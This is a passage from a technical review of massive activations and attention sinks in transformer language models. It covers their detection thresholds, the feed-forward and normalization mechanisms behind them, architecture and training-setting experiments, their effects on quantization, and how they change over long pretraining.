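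The thresholds work poorly for small models. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) reports a largest-to-median ratio of 3,200 in Pythia 12B but only 83 in Pythia 14M, whose largest values also stay below 100. The smaller model still has a sharp spike in a few fixed channels. It was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, so undertraining can't explain why it misses the thresholds. Spikes tend to be larger in larger models of the same family, and the thresholds suit models with billions of parameters.

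Larger models can also miss the thresholds for massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared each value with the median for its own token and found that 20 of 24 recent checkpoints met both thresholds. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 7,968 but failed because that token's median was 13.9, a ratio of only about 574. The size of the spike and its ratio to the median are more informative for comparing models than whether each model meets the thresholds.

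Attention sinks also need a threshold. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the attention that the first token receives from all T positions in a sequence:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}$$

A head has a sink if α is above a threshold ε, and the sink ratio is the share of the model's heads that have a sink. Gu and colleagues use ε = 0.3 and T = 64. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, α would be about 0.07, so a sink head gives the first token at least four times as much attention as an even spread would. They say there is no principled way to pick ε, and chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and makes the result less sensitive to sequence length.

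By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports only 46% for the later Llama 3.1 8B, but it uses a threshold of 0.8. Sink ratios from different papers are comparable only if the thresholds match.

### How a feed-forward block creates the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the mechanism through Llama and Qwen models. They count the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate blocks, so a model with 32 layers has 64 blocks. The spike usually comes from one or two early feed-forward blocks, which compute

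$$F(h) = W_{down}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}h)\odot(W_{up}h)\big)$$

Here h is the normalized vector of one token. Two matrices each turn it into a longer vector, the block multiplies these two vectors entry by entry, and W_down converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. SiLU is the function x/(1+e⁻ˣ), which is close to x when x is large and positive. In Llama 2 7B, SiLU left the vectors of spiking tokens almost unchanged. Without it, every output is a sum of products of two linear functions of h, which makes it quadratic in h. For output channel k,

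$$F(h)_k \approx h^{\top}S_k h \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where S_k is a symmetric matrix computed from the block's weights. In the channels that spike, one eigenvalue λ_k of this matrix is far larger than the others, and s is its eigenvector. The block therefore amplifies whatever part of h points along s, and it squares that part first.

Squaring makes the block very selective. In a model with 4,096 channels, the normalized vector has length 64 (leaving out the learned scale factors), and its component along a random direction is typically about 1. If a token's vector has a cosine of 0.5 with s, its component along s is 32, and the output is 32² = 1,024 times as large as for a component of 1. All the spiking channels share nearly the same s, so they spike together, and their values keep the same ratios because each λ_k is fixed.

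Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input channel to this block, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether the spike forms. If so, the trigger may be simpler still, with s lying mostly along one channel.

The first token triggers the block because it has no earlier tokens and can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards s. In Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of the 128,256 vocabulary tokens (99.77%) produce a spike when they come first. The exceptions across the models tested are mostly rare characters whose embeddings are still close to their random starting values, probably because they seldom appeared in training. Full stops and line breaks can spike later in a text because, like the first token, they attend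 almost entirely to themselves in some early heads.

Some models don't follow this pattern. *House of Cards*, a 2024 study of the weights behind these spikes, found that Mistral 7B spikes at the first full stop rather than the first token, unless the text opens with the beginning-of-sequence token. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that large values in Gemma and Qwen3.5 build up gradually over many layers rather than in one jump.

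Once a spike is in the residual stream, it stays there, because each block only adds to the stream. Middle blocks typically add values to the spiking channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. Without this cancellation, the last normalization would leave little except the spike, and a full stop with a spike in the middle of a text would carry almost no information for predicting the next word.

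In Llama 3 8B, the spike occupies channels 788, 1384 and 4062. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's vector becomes much longer than the others from layer 2 onwards, which suggests that the spike comes from block 4, that layer's feed-forward block. Block 64, the last feed-forward block, cancels it. The pattern is similar in Llama 2 7B, where the spike starts in block 4 and ends in block 62.

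### How normalization turns a spike into a sink

Attention never receives the raw spike, because RMSNorm rescales the vector first. The example below omits the learned scale factors and shows two invented tokens, each with four channels, before and after a feed-forward block adds 1,000 to the first channel.

| | Vector | Root mean square | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (1, 1, −2, 2) | 1.58 | (0.63, 0.63, −1.26, 1.26) |
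| Token B | (2, −3, 1, 2) | 2.12 | (0.94, −1.41, 0.47, 0.94) |
| Token A with spike | (1001, 1, −2, 2) | 500.5 | (2.000, 0.002, −0.004, 0.004) |
| Token B with spike | (1002, −3, 1, 2) | 501.0 | (2.000, −0.006, 0.002, 0.004) |

The two tokens have little in common before the spike, but afterwards normalization gives them nearly the same vector, with one large entry and three close to zero. The large entry can't exceed the square root of the number of channels, a limit of 2 here and 64 in Llama 3 8B. Raising the spike from 1,000 to 10,000 would therefore barely change what the attention heads receive. A real model has a few spiking channels in fixed ratios, so its normalized vector has a few large entries instead of one.

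Each head multiplies this vector by its key matrix. Since the vector is nearly the same for any token that spikes, so is the key. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens align more closely with this fixed key than with the keys of other tokens, and the spiking token becomes a sink. For example, if its score is 5 higher than the score of each of 63 other tokens, it receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 63), or about 70%, of the attention. In other heads, the queries align no more closely with the fixed key than with other keys, and no sink forms.

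Gu and colleagues confirmed in Llama 3 8B that the first token draws attention because of the direction of its keys. These keys are shorter than those of other tokens, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. The first token's value vectors are also short, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

A test with repeated tokens fits this explanation. If a text consists of one repeated token, every position computes the same vector as the first, so they all spike. Llama 3 8B's sink ratio then drops from 99% to zero because no position stands out. The order in which the spike and the sink appear also fits. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, a 2026 analysis of three models, found that the spike appears two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same depth in Llama.

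### Removing one without the other

To test whether sinks need spikes, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the design at a time. They measured perplexity on web text, the largest activation, and the sink ratio with ε = 0.3 and T = 64, counting sinks at any token in the first half of the sequence.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
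|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gates, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Feed-forward blocks made linear | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
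| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output before it enters the residual stream, which limits how much one block can add. This shrinks the spike to about a seventh of its size but hardly changes the sink ratio. In the QKNorm version, the normalization before attention applies only to the queries and keys, and the spike almost disappears.

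DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately. One huge entry no longer shrinks the others, so a spike can't produce a nearly constant vector. The spikes stay small, but the sink ratio rises to 61%. The model still uses the first token as a sink, so it must distinguish that token in some other way. Spikes are therefore only one way to create sinks.

Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a number computed from the current token's vector, which can switch the head off. This removes nearly all the sinks and most of the spike, with no loss in perplexity. A fixed gate that ignores the current token removes neither. In the last two rows, models without a quadratic feed-forward block still develop a spike, though it is smaller and builds up over several layers, and they have even more sinks.

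An extra normalization at the output of a model's layers doesn't guarantee small spikes. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma 3 grew beyond about 65,000, the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, and produced infinite values. Developers traced the excessive values to this normalization. Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a peak of 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B, the highest of any model they tested.

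These ablations also come from lightly trained models. The stated budget of 100 billion tokens is about 14 tokens per parameter, below the compute-optimal ratio, and the step count and batch size in the appendix would give only 10 billion tokens. The experiments show what the architecture allows, but a heavily trained model might depend more on its spikes or sinks.

### What sinks are for

The most common explanation is that sinks absorb a head's attention when it has nothing useful to retrieve. Attending to a first token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works this way: it attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker.

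Gu and colleagues tested the idea in small models by giving every head an extra key whose value vector was zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, the massive activations vanished, and the loss stayed the same. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already removed massive activations from GPT-2 with a similar change. Gu and colleagues then replaced the usual attention weights with sigmoid weights that don't have to add up to one. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this reduced the sink ratio from 45% to 2% and again left no massive activations, though the loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07.

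Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model against over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink does little mixing. If so, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In models with about 120 million parameters, Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks after training on sequences of 128 tokens and many more after training on longer ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads above their sink threshold of 0.8 rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Meta trained all three on about 15 trillion tokens, so this share rose as the number of tokens per parameter fell.

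One direct test of over-mixing changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when the prompt lacked the beginning-of-sequence marker, which also removed the sink. But removing the marker may disrupt more than the sink. In a small model that the same study trained with the marker always in first place, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so some of the spread in Gemma could occur because the model no longer works properly.

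Sinks may also help heads focus on nearby tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that sink heads give most of their remaining attention to recent tokens. They suggest the sink draws attention away from distant tokens when those tokens are not useful. The sink ratio stayed between 42% and 46% whether the longest training context was 256 or 4,096 tokens. It fell to 13% when they computed the loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, and to about 1% when those positions started at 2,048.

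That result fits poorly with the over-mixing account, under which we would expect many sinks in models trained only for long contexts. However, the sink ratio was measured on 64-token sequences, and these models were never trained to make predictions at such early positions, so part of the collapse may be due to the measurement.

The surplus-attention explanation has the best support, because several different changes that let a head do nothing also remove the sinks at the first token. Over-mixing and short range are compatible with it, since both are reasons a head might work better if it ignores most of the text.

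None of this explains why the spikes are so large, given that normalization hides their size from the attention heads. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the size matters for the gradients that training sends backwards through the network. The gradient for the value vector of token s is

$$\nabla_{v_s}L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

where g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position t. If 1,000 tokens each give the first token 70% of their attention, the weights in its sum add up to 700, while those of the other tokens average 0.3. The gradients partly cancel, so the actual imbalance is smaller. In models including Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

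RMSNorm can damp this gradient. On the way back, it scales a gradient by at most

$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where x is the vector before normalization and the γ_i are the learned scale factors. A vector 100 times as long lowers this limit to a hundredth. On this account, training enlarges the first token's vector because that keeps its gradients under control.

Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), where C is a positive constant. It mostly affects short value vectors, such as those of sink tokens, and damps their gradients. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from 40 times the average to about 6 times. The sinks remained, but the spikes shrank. The spikes also shrank in a control that changed only the gradients, which is good evidence that gradients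 help cause the spikes.

Gradient pressure from sinks doesn't easily explain the largest spikes in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments. The models trained only on later positions had few measured sinks, so their first tokens should have been under less gradient pressure, yet their spikes mostly exceeded 30,000. Unless those models have sinks that the 64-token test misses, something else must also enlarge the spikes.

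### Why massive activations are hard to quantize

The quantization described so far rounds only the weights and leaves the activations at 16 bits. To multiply with fast integer arithmetic, the software has to round the activations too, usually to 8 bits. Weights are fixed, so a program can choose their scales once and correct for the rounding errors, as GPTQ does. Activations change with every text, so the software must either set their range in advance from sample texts or compute it as the model runs.

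Suppose a program converted the whole output of a middle layer in Llama 2 7B to 8-bit integers using one scale. The largest value is 2,622 and the largest 8-bit integer is 127, so the step is 2,622/127, or about 21, and anything with a magnitude below about 10 rounds to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the hundredth-largest value at 10.6, so only about 100 of the roughly 40,000 values would remain nonzero.

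In practice, quantization rounds the inputs to each weight matrix, which have often passed through a normalization that limits the spike. The input to W_down does not pass through such a normalization in the block that creates the spike. Chen, Lin and Yao rounded weights and activations to 8 bits in models with 1 billion parameters and tested them on finding facts hidden in a text of 2,048 tokens. With one fixed activation scale for each matrix input, the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its ability. Rounding only the W_down matrices and their inputs had almost the same effect.

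Both models performed almost as well as at 16 bits when each token had its own scale, computed as the model ran. This works because massive activations occur at very few tokens, so the coarse steps affect only those tokens. Per-token scaling is less useful for outlier features, which are channels with moderately large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten such channels in Llama 2 7B, none of which had massive activations.

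Massive activations could still make weight rounding worse indirectly. The blocks that create them contain a few unusually large weights in W_down, which widen the rounding step for neighbouring weights. It is unclear how much this adds to the quantization loss.

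## How massive activations and attention sinks change as training continues

A newly initialized model has no massive activations or attention sinks. Both appear early in training, by around the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so their presence is not a sign of overtraining. Later changes are slower and less well studied, with few measurements beyond a trillion tokens. In the Pythia checkpoints, a few channels dominate the massive activations early, and the activations become more concentrated in those channels until the end of training.

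### When sinks first appear

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, for 20,000 steps of 1 million tokens each. Attention sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, at 17 to 33 tokens per parameter, and became more pronounced as training went on. By the end, 18% of the heads had a sink.

These runs used a sample of 5 billion tokens, so the model saw each passage about four times. Gu and colleagues then reduced the sample in stages to 50 million tokens but kept the number of steps the same. With too little text, the sinks disappeared. These models also overfitted, but a separate check suggested that overfitting wasn't why the sinks disappeared. Training for many steps is therefore not enough to produce sinks if the text repeats too often.

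A lower learning rate also delayed attention sinks and left fewer of them, even when Gu and colleagues added training steps to compensate. Two models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter can therefore have quite different sink ratios.

### A curve for the growth of the spike

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues followed massive activations through dozens of checkpoints of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer, they divided the largest activation by the median and fitted this ratio with a curve that has five parameters:

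$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\ln x + K,\qquad x = ct + t_0$$

Here t is the training step, and x is the same time on a rescaled clock, with c setting its speed and t₀ its starting point. The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly at first and then more slowly. The exponential eventually pulls it back down towards the final level K. A sets the height of the rise, and κ sets how soon the exponential takes over. The peak comes where

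$$x\ln x = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

which is at x ≈ 5.7 for κ = 0.1 and at x ≈ 29.5 for κ = 0.01. If κ is very small, training ends long before the peak, and the curve looks like a plain logarithm.

Pythia's layers show both shapes. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio rose quickly, peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, which have the largest spikes, it mostly kept rising until training ended at step 143,000. The curve fitted all 188 layers well, with a mean R² of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit).

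The curve fits the data well but may not be reliable beyond it. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues allowed only positive values of κ, which force the ratio to eventually peak and decline. The formula therefore predicts a decline in the middle layers too, but this prediction comes from the constraint, not from anything observed in those layers. The researchers also tried to predict the five parameters from each model's architecture. This worked fairly well for the final level K but hardly at all for c, which most influences when the peak comes.

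The early peaks suggest that tokens per parameter may be the wrong measure for tracking this process. Every Pythia model had seen about 126 billion tokens by step 60,000, which is 10 tokens per parameter for the 12-billion-parameter model and 9,000 for the 14-million-parameter model. If the outer layers of both peak within those 60,000 steps, the number of updates, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay might explain the timing better than tokens per parameter does.

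### Why activations stop growing

The ratio of the spike to the median can rise even while the spike shrinks, if the median falls faster. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) measured the spike and the median separately. They trained a 51-million-parameter model on about 2 billion tokens, or 39 per parameter. In its fifth layer, the ratio rose throughout training to about 400, but the spike peaked halfway through and then declined.

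Ordinary channels behaved similarly. Of the channels with sizeable values at the sink token, all 98 in the second layer and 382 of 398 in the fifth rose and then fell. Channels with larger values tended to peak later.

To find the cause, McClendon and colleagues went back to a checkpoint near the peak and trained it for another 8,000 steps on identical batches, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept growing without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate decayed on its usual schedule. Weight decay therefore causes the decline in the overall scale of activations, and learning-rate decay makes the decline larger. The result is less clear for the massive activation, which was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of declining.

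They also repeated the training with weight decay λ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and at a lower value. The peak size was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halved it.

A simple balance between growth and decay can produce this relationship. Let w be the weights that write to the spiking channel, and suppose that the spike's size is proportional to their length ‖w‖. With AdamW, that length changes at a rate of about

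$$\frac{d\|w\|}{dt} = \eta\,(F-\lambda\|w\|)$$

where η is the learning rate and F is the push that the optimizer's updates give the weights along their own direction. Weight decay pulls harder as the weights grow. If the push weakens at the same time, as F = c/‖w‖ for some constant c, growth stops when the two are equal:

$$\frac{c}{\|w\|} = \lambda\|w\| \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|w\| = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

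McClendon and colleagues chose this form for F because it gives the exponent they had measured, but it also has some independent support. Under the same equation, ‖w‖ grows as the square root of training time before weight decay has much effect, and the measured weights did grow this way.

The balance explains why the spike stops growing but not why it then shrinks, since on its own it would lead to a plateau. At λ = 0.1, the length of the weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 during the decline, while the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The spike lost about a fifth of its size even though the weights behind it grew, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

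It is also uncertain how much of this applies to Pythia, which used a weight decay of only 0.01. At a typical peak learning rate of 0.0003 and with a cosine schedule, decay that weak would by itself shrink a weight by only about a fifth over all 143,000 steps, compared with about three quarters in the 51-million-parameter model. McClendon and colleagues also estimated the push on individual channels in Pythia 410M at three checkpoints between steps 16,000 and 48,000. The push was stronger than the decay both in channels that survived and in channels that later collapsed, so by the balance rule the channels that later collapsed should have been growing.

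### How the spike concentrates in a few channels

The channels that carry the spike depend on the random seed used in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia 410M trained with different seeds. The three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the standard version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The spiking channels of Llama 3 8B presumably have no special role in the architecture either, and repeating its training would probably have produced different ones.

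In the standard Pythia 410M, the three channels with the largest activations at the end of training had already taken the top three places by about step 4,000, and they kept them from then on. Each Pythia step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so step 4,000 corresponds to about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio of the largest channel to the median had largely settled by step 10,000, or about 50 tokens per parameter. This may be consistent with the slow rise in Pythia's middle layers, since a logarithmic curve can look settled while it is still climbing.

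Another measure, isolation, kept changing for much longer. To compute it, McClendon and colleagues sorted the 15 largest channels at the sink token by size, divided each value by the next one down, and took the largest ratio. If the top values are 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60, the isolation is only about 1.2, because the values fall gradually. If they are 100, 90, 85, 5 and 4, it is 85/5 = 17, because the first three are far larger than the rest. In Pythia 410M, isolation rose from near 1 to about 17 by the end of training.

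| Change in Pythia 410M | Training step | Tokens | Tokens per parameter (D/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final top three channels take the lead | about 4,000 | 8B | 20 |
| The ratio of largest to median largely settles | about 10,000 | 21B | 50 |
| The top three hold 55% of the sink vector's squared length | 16,000 | 34B | 80 |
| The top three hold 99%, and isolation reaches about 17 | 143,000 | 300B | 730 |

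Only the last of these changes, the fading of the middle-sized channels, clearly belongs to overtraining. A compute-optimal model should already have its spiking channels, and most of the gap between the largest channel and the median should appear soon afterwards. The middle-sized channels fade much later. In Pythia 410M, they faded at different times, and the channel that was initially fourth largest was among those that collapsed. The top three grew and then declined mildly. The total size of the sink token's vector also peaked and declined, so the surviving channels were not simply accounting for a larger share of a fixed total.

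The learning rate was falling for nearly all of this period, and nobody has repeated the measurement with a constant learning rate. The concentration could therefore depend partly on learning-rate decay, as quantization damage does. McClendon and colleagues tested several explanations for why some large channels survive and others collapse, including differences in their gradients, but none explained the difference.

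As the sink token's squared length concentrates in three channels, its input to the attention heads should become more similar from one text to the next. Suppose the sink tokens in two texts have equally long vectors, with identical values in the top three channels and orthogonal values in the rest. The cosine between them would then equal the top three channels' share of the squared length, rising from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at step 143,000. The real change may be smaller, because the sink token's other channels could also have been similar across texts at the earlier step.

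At step 16,000, the sink didn't depend much on any single channel. Setting one of the three surviving channels to zero throughout the network lowered average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. McClendon and colleagues ran this test only at step 16,000, on one passage of text, so it doesn't show whether the sink becomes easier to disrupt once the other large channels have faded.

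The gradients that reach the sink token seem to depend little on which channels make its vector large. Chen, Lin and Yao had proposed that a large vector protects the token from large gradients. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest channels one at a time in the 51-million-parameter model, the gradient changed each time in inverse proportion to the size of the whole vector. Removing the massive activation changed that size by only about 5%.

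They also doubled the massive activation and continued training, and the vector lost 73% of its excess size within 300 steps. When they spread an equal increase over the 16 largest channels instead, it lost 71%. The large channels in this model still formed a continuous range of sizes, so the results may not apply to a heavily trained model in which three channels account for almost all of the vector's size.

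### Doubling the tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model

Early training also changes sinks and spikes in larger models, and it can increase one while decreasing the other. Besides the architectural experiments described earlier, Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the training settings of their 7-billion-parameter model. The standard run used 100 billion tokens, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1.

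| Change from the standard run | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| No learning-rate decay | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| Peak learning rate a quarter as high | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Peak learning rate twice as high | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Adam's β₂ at 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |

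Doubling the number of tokens raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3% and halved the largest activation. Based on the stated budgets, however, the two runs used only 14 and 29 tokens per parameter. Both are close to the compute-optimal ratio, so the comparison doesn't show what happens in overtrained models.

Llama 2 7B offers a rough guide to what happens with further training, since it has nearly the same design as the models in these runs but was trained on 290 tokens per parameter, though on different text. Gu and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 92.5% for it with the same threshold and sequence length, so sinks probably continue to spread well past the compute-optimal point. The spike doesn't seem to keep shrinking at the same pace. Llama 2 7B's largest activation is about 2,600, whereas it would be about 190 if the spike had halved with every doubling of the tokens.

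Llama 3 8B, trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, has a sink ratio of 99.0%, which leaves almost no room for a further rise. But more tokens per parameter don't always go with more sinks. The larger Pythia models tend to have more sinks than the smaller ones, despite having fewer tokens per parameter. Instruction tuning makes little difference in the Llama models; the chat version of Llama 3 8B has a ratio of 98.9%.

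Removing weight decay more than tripled the spike, as the experiments with the small model suggested, and lowered the sink ratio. Gu and colleagues found a similar effect on sinks in their small models, where the ratio rose from 15% without weight decay to 18% at the usual setting of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5. At 2.0, the model trained poorly and the ratio fell to 6%. Moderate weight decay seems to increase the number of sinks while keeping the spike smaller.

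This could help explain the effect of doubling the tokens. At the same settings, a run twice as long has about twice as much total weight decay, which would favour smaller spikes and more sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One way to test it would be to reduce λ in the longer run.

They suggest instead that the sink ratio reflects how well the optimization has gone, since poor learning rates and other bad settings lowered it. The run without learning-rate decay doesn't fit this idea, because it had more sinks than the standard run but a worse perplexity (10.7 versus 10.1). It also had a smaller spike, so learning-rate decay alone can't explain why the spike shrank in the longer run. Each row of the table describes a single training run, and McClendon and colleagues' results with different seeds suggest that some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

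### Measurements beyond a trillion tokens

Chen, Tian and colleagues provide the only series of measurements at this scale that is easy to compare with the Pythia results. They tested four checkpoints of Ling-mini, which has about 16 billion parameters and uses about 1.4 billion for each token.

| Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 7,648 |
| 10 trillion | 9,024 |
| 15 trillion | 9,600 |
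| 20 trillion | 10,240 |

The largest activation rose by 34% while the number of tokens quadrupled. When Chen, Tian and colleagues tested their method's stability on four models, using smaller samples of text changed the maximum by up to about 10%. The last two increases, of 6% and 7%, could therefore be noise, but the overall rise probably isn't.

This increase is the opposite of the late decline in Pythia 410M. Ling-mini's design or optimizer settings may explain the difference, and Chen, Tian and colleagues don't claim that the additional tokens caused the increase. They also recorded the largest value anywhere in the network, not the size of particular channels at the sink token. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that massive activations generally shrink in very long runs.

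No published study appears to have tracked massive activations or attention sinks through the checkpoints of OLMo 2, SmolLM3 or Apertus, although the checkpoints are public and researchers have used them for other purposes. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) covers 45 OLMo 2 checkpoints, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens, and counts the attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in a text. The count stayed at about 100 until 2 trillion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold. So attention heads can still change a lot after 2 trillion tokens, and their sinks might change with them.

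Apertus would be the best model to test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used its 8-billion-parameter version, whose developers released a checkpoint about every 210 billion tokens. The series reaches 15 trillion tokens, which gives it the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Llama 3 8B. Measuring the sink ratio and the largest activations would only require running each checkpoint on a small sample of text. The learning rate was constant for much of the run, so the measurements would also help separate the effects of more tokens and learning-rate decay.

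### Long training without massive activations

A language model can train on a lot of text without developing massive activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, or about 710 tokens per parameter, and it remained free of the usual outliers throughout. Pythia 410M finished training at nearly the same ratio.

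The most important change was to the optimizer. Adam rescales each weight's updates separately, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can receive large updates. In Pythia 410M, McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients pushed the large channels' weights upwards at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far too weak to resist a weight decay of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push was stronger than the decay.

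Park and colleagues used Muon instead, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It starts from the matrix of averaged gradients, written as a product of rotations U and V and a diagonal matrix Σ of strengths, and removes the strengths:

$$G = U\Sigma V^{\top}\ \mapsto\ UV^{\top}$$

The update is then equally strong in every direction and doesn't favor any single channel. This made training only about 2% slower than with Adam.

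Muon wasn't enough on its own, because RMSNorm's learned factors can also make some channels stand out. Park and colleagues therefore replaced those factors with one factor for the whole vector. They still trained the embeddings with Adam to save compute, but added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread any outliers over many channels. After training, a developer can merge that matrix into the embeddings.

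To measure the outliers, they used excess kurtosis:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3$$

Here μ is the mean of the activations and σ is their standard deviation. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and very large if a few values dwarf the rest. For example, one huge value among 1,800 negligible ones would give about 1,800. In models trained on 100 billion tokens for comparison, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with Muon for everything except the embeddings, and 0.04 with all three changes. Muon with just one of the other two changes gave 67 or 703, depending on which one.

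Removing the outliers barely reduced accuracy at 16 bits. The Adam model averaged 41.5% on ten benchmarks, and the model with all three changes averaged 41.4%. When Park and colleagues rounded the weights, activations, and stored keys and values to 4 bits, the Adam model's average fell to 26.8% and the other model's fell to 37.5%. Both models were trained on only about 70 tokens per parameter, so these results don't show how the gap between the two methods changes in a much longer run.

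The trillion-token model still had attention sinks, with some heads putting most of their attention on particular tokens, but those tokens had no massive activations. Attention sinks without massive activations, which also appeared in some of the lightly trained 7-billion-parameter models, can therefore persist through a long training run.

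## How the dimensionality of representations changes over long training

Researchers have found that the number of dimensions a model's representations use falls, rises and falls again during pretraining. The first fall and much of the rise happen before the compute-optimal point. There are fewer measurements from heavily overtrained models, and the direction of change differs between them.

### Two measures of dimensionality

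The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) that are above zero. In a trained network that is usually all of them, including many that are tiny, so researchers use the effective rank instead. It converts the singular values s₁, s₂, … into shares of their total and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

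Here are two invented matrices that both have a rank of 4.

| Spectrum | Singular values | Shares | Effective rank | Effective rank from squared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Steep | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.53, 0.27, 0.13, 0.07 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The last column matters because studies of activations often start from the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring exaggerates the differences between the values, so the same data gets a lower effective rank. Effective ranks from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same convention.

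The second measure is the decay exponent. When researchers sort the eigenvalues of a language model's activations from largest to smallest, they roughly follow a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-a}$$

A flat spectrum has a = 0. With a = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with a = 2 it is a hundredth. A larger exponent means fewer directions hold most of the variance. Unlike effective rank, the exponent doesn't depend on the width of the model. With a = 1, the effective rank would be about 280 for a model with 2,048 channels and about 430 for one with 4,096, although their spectra have the same shape.

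### Collapse, expansion and compression

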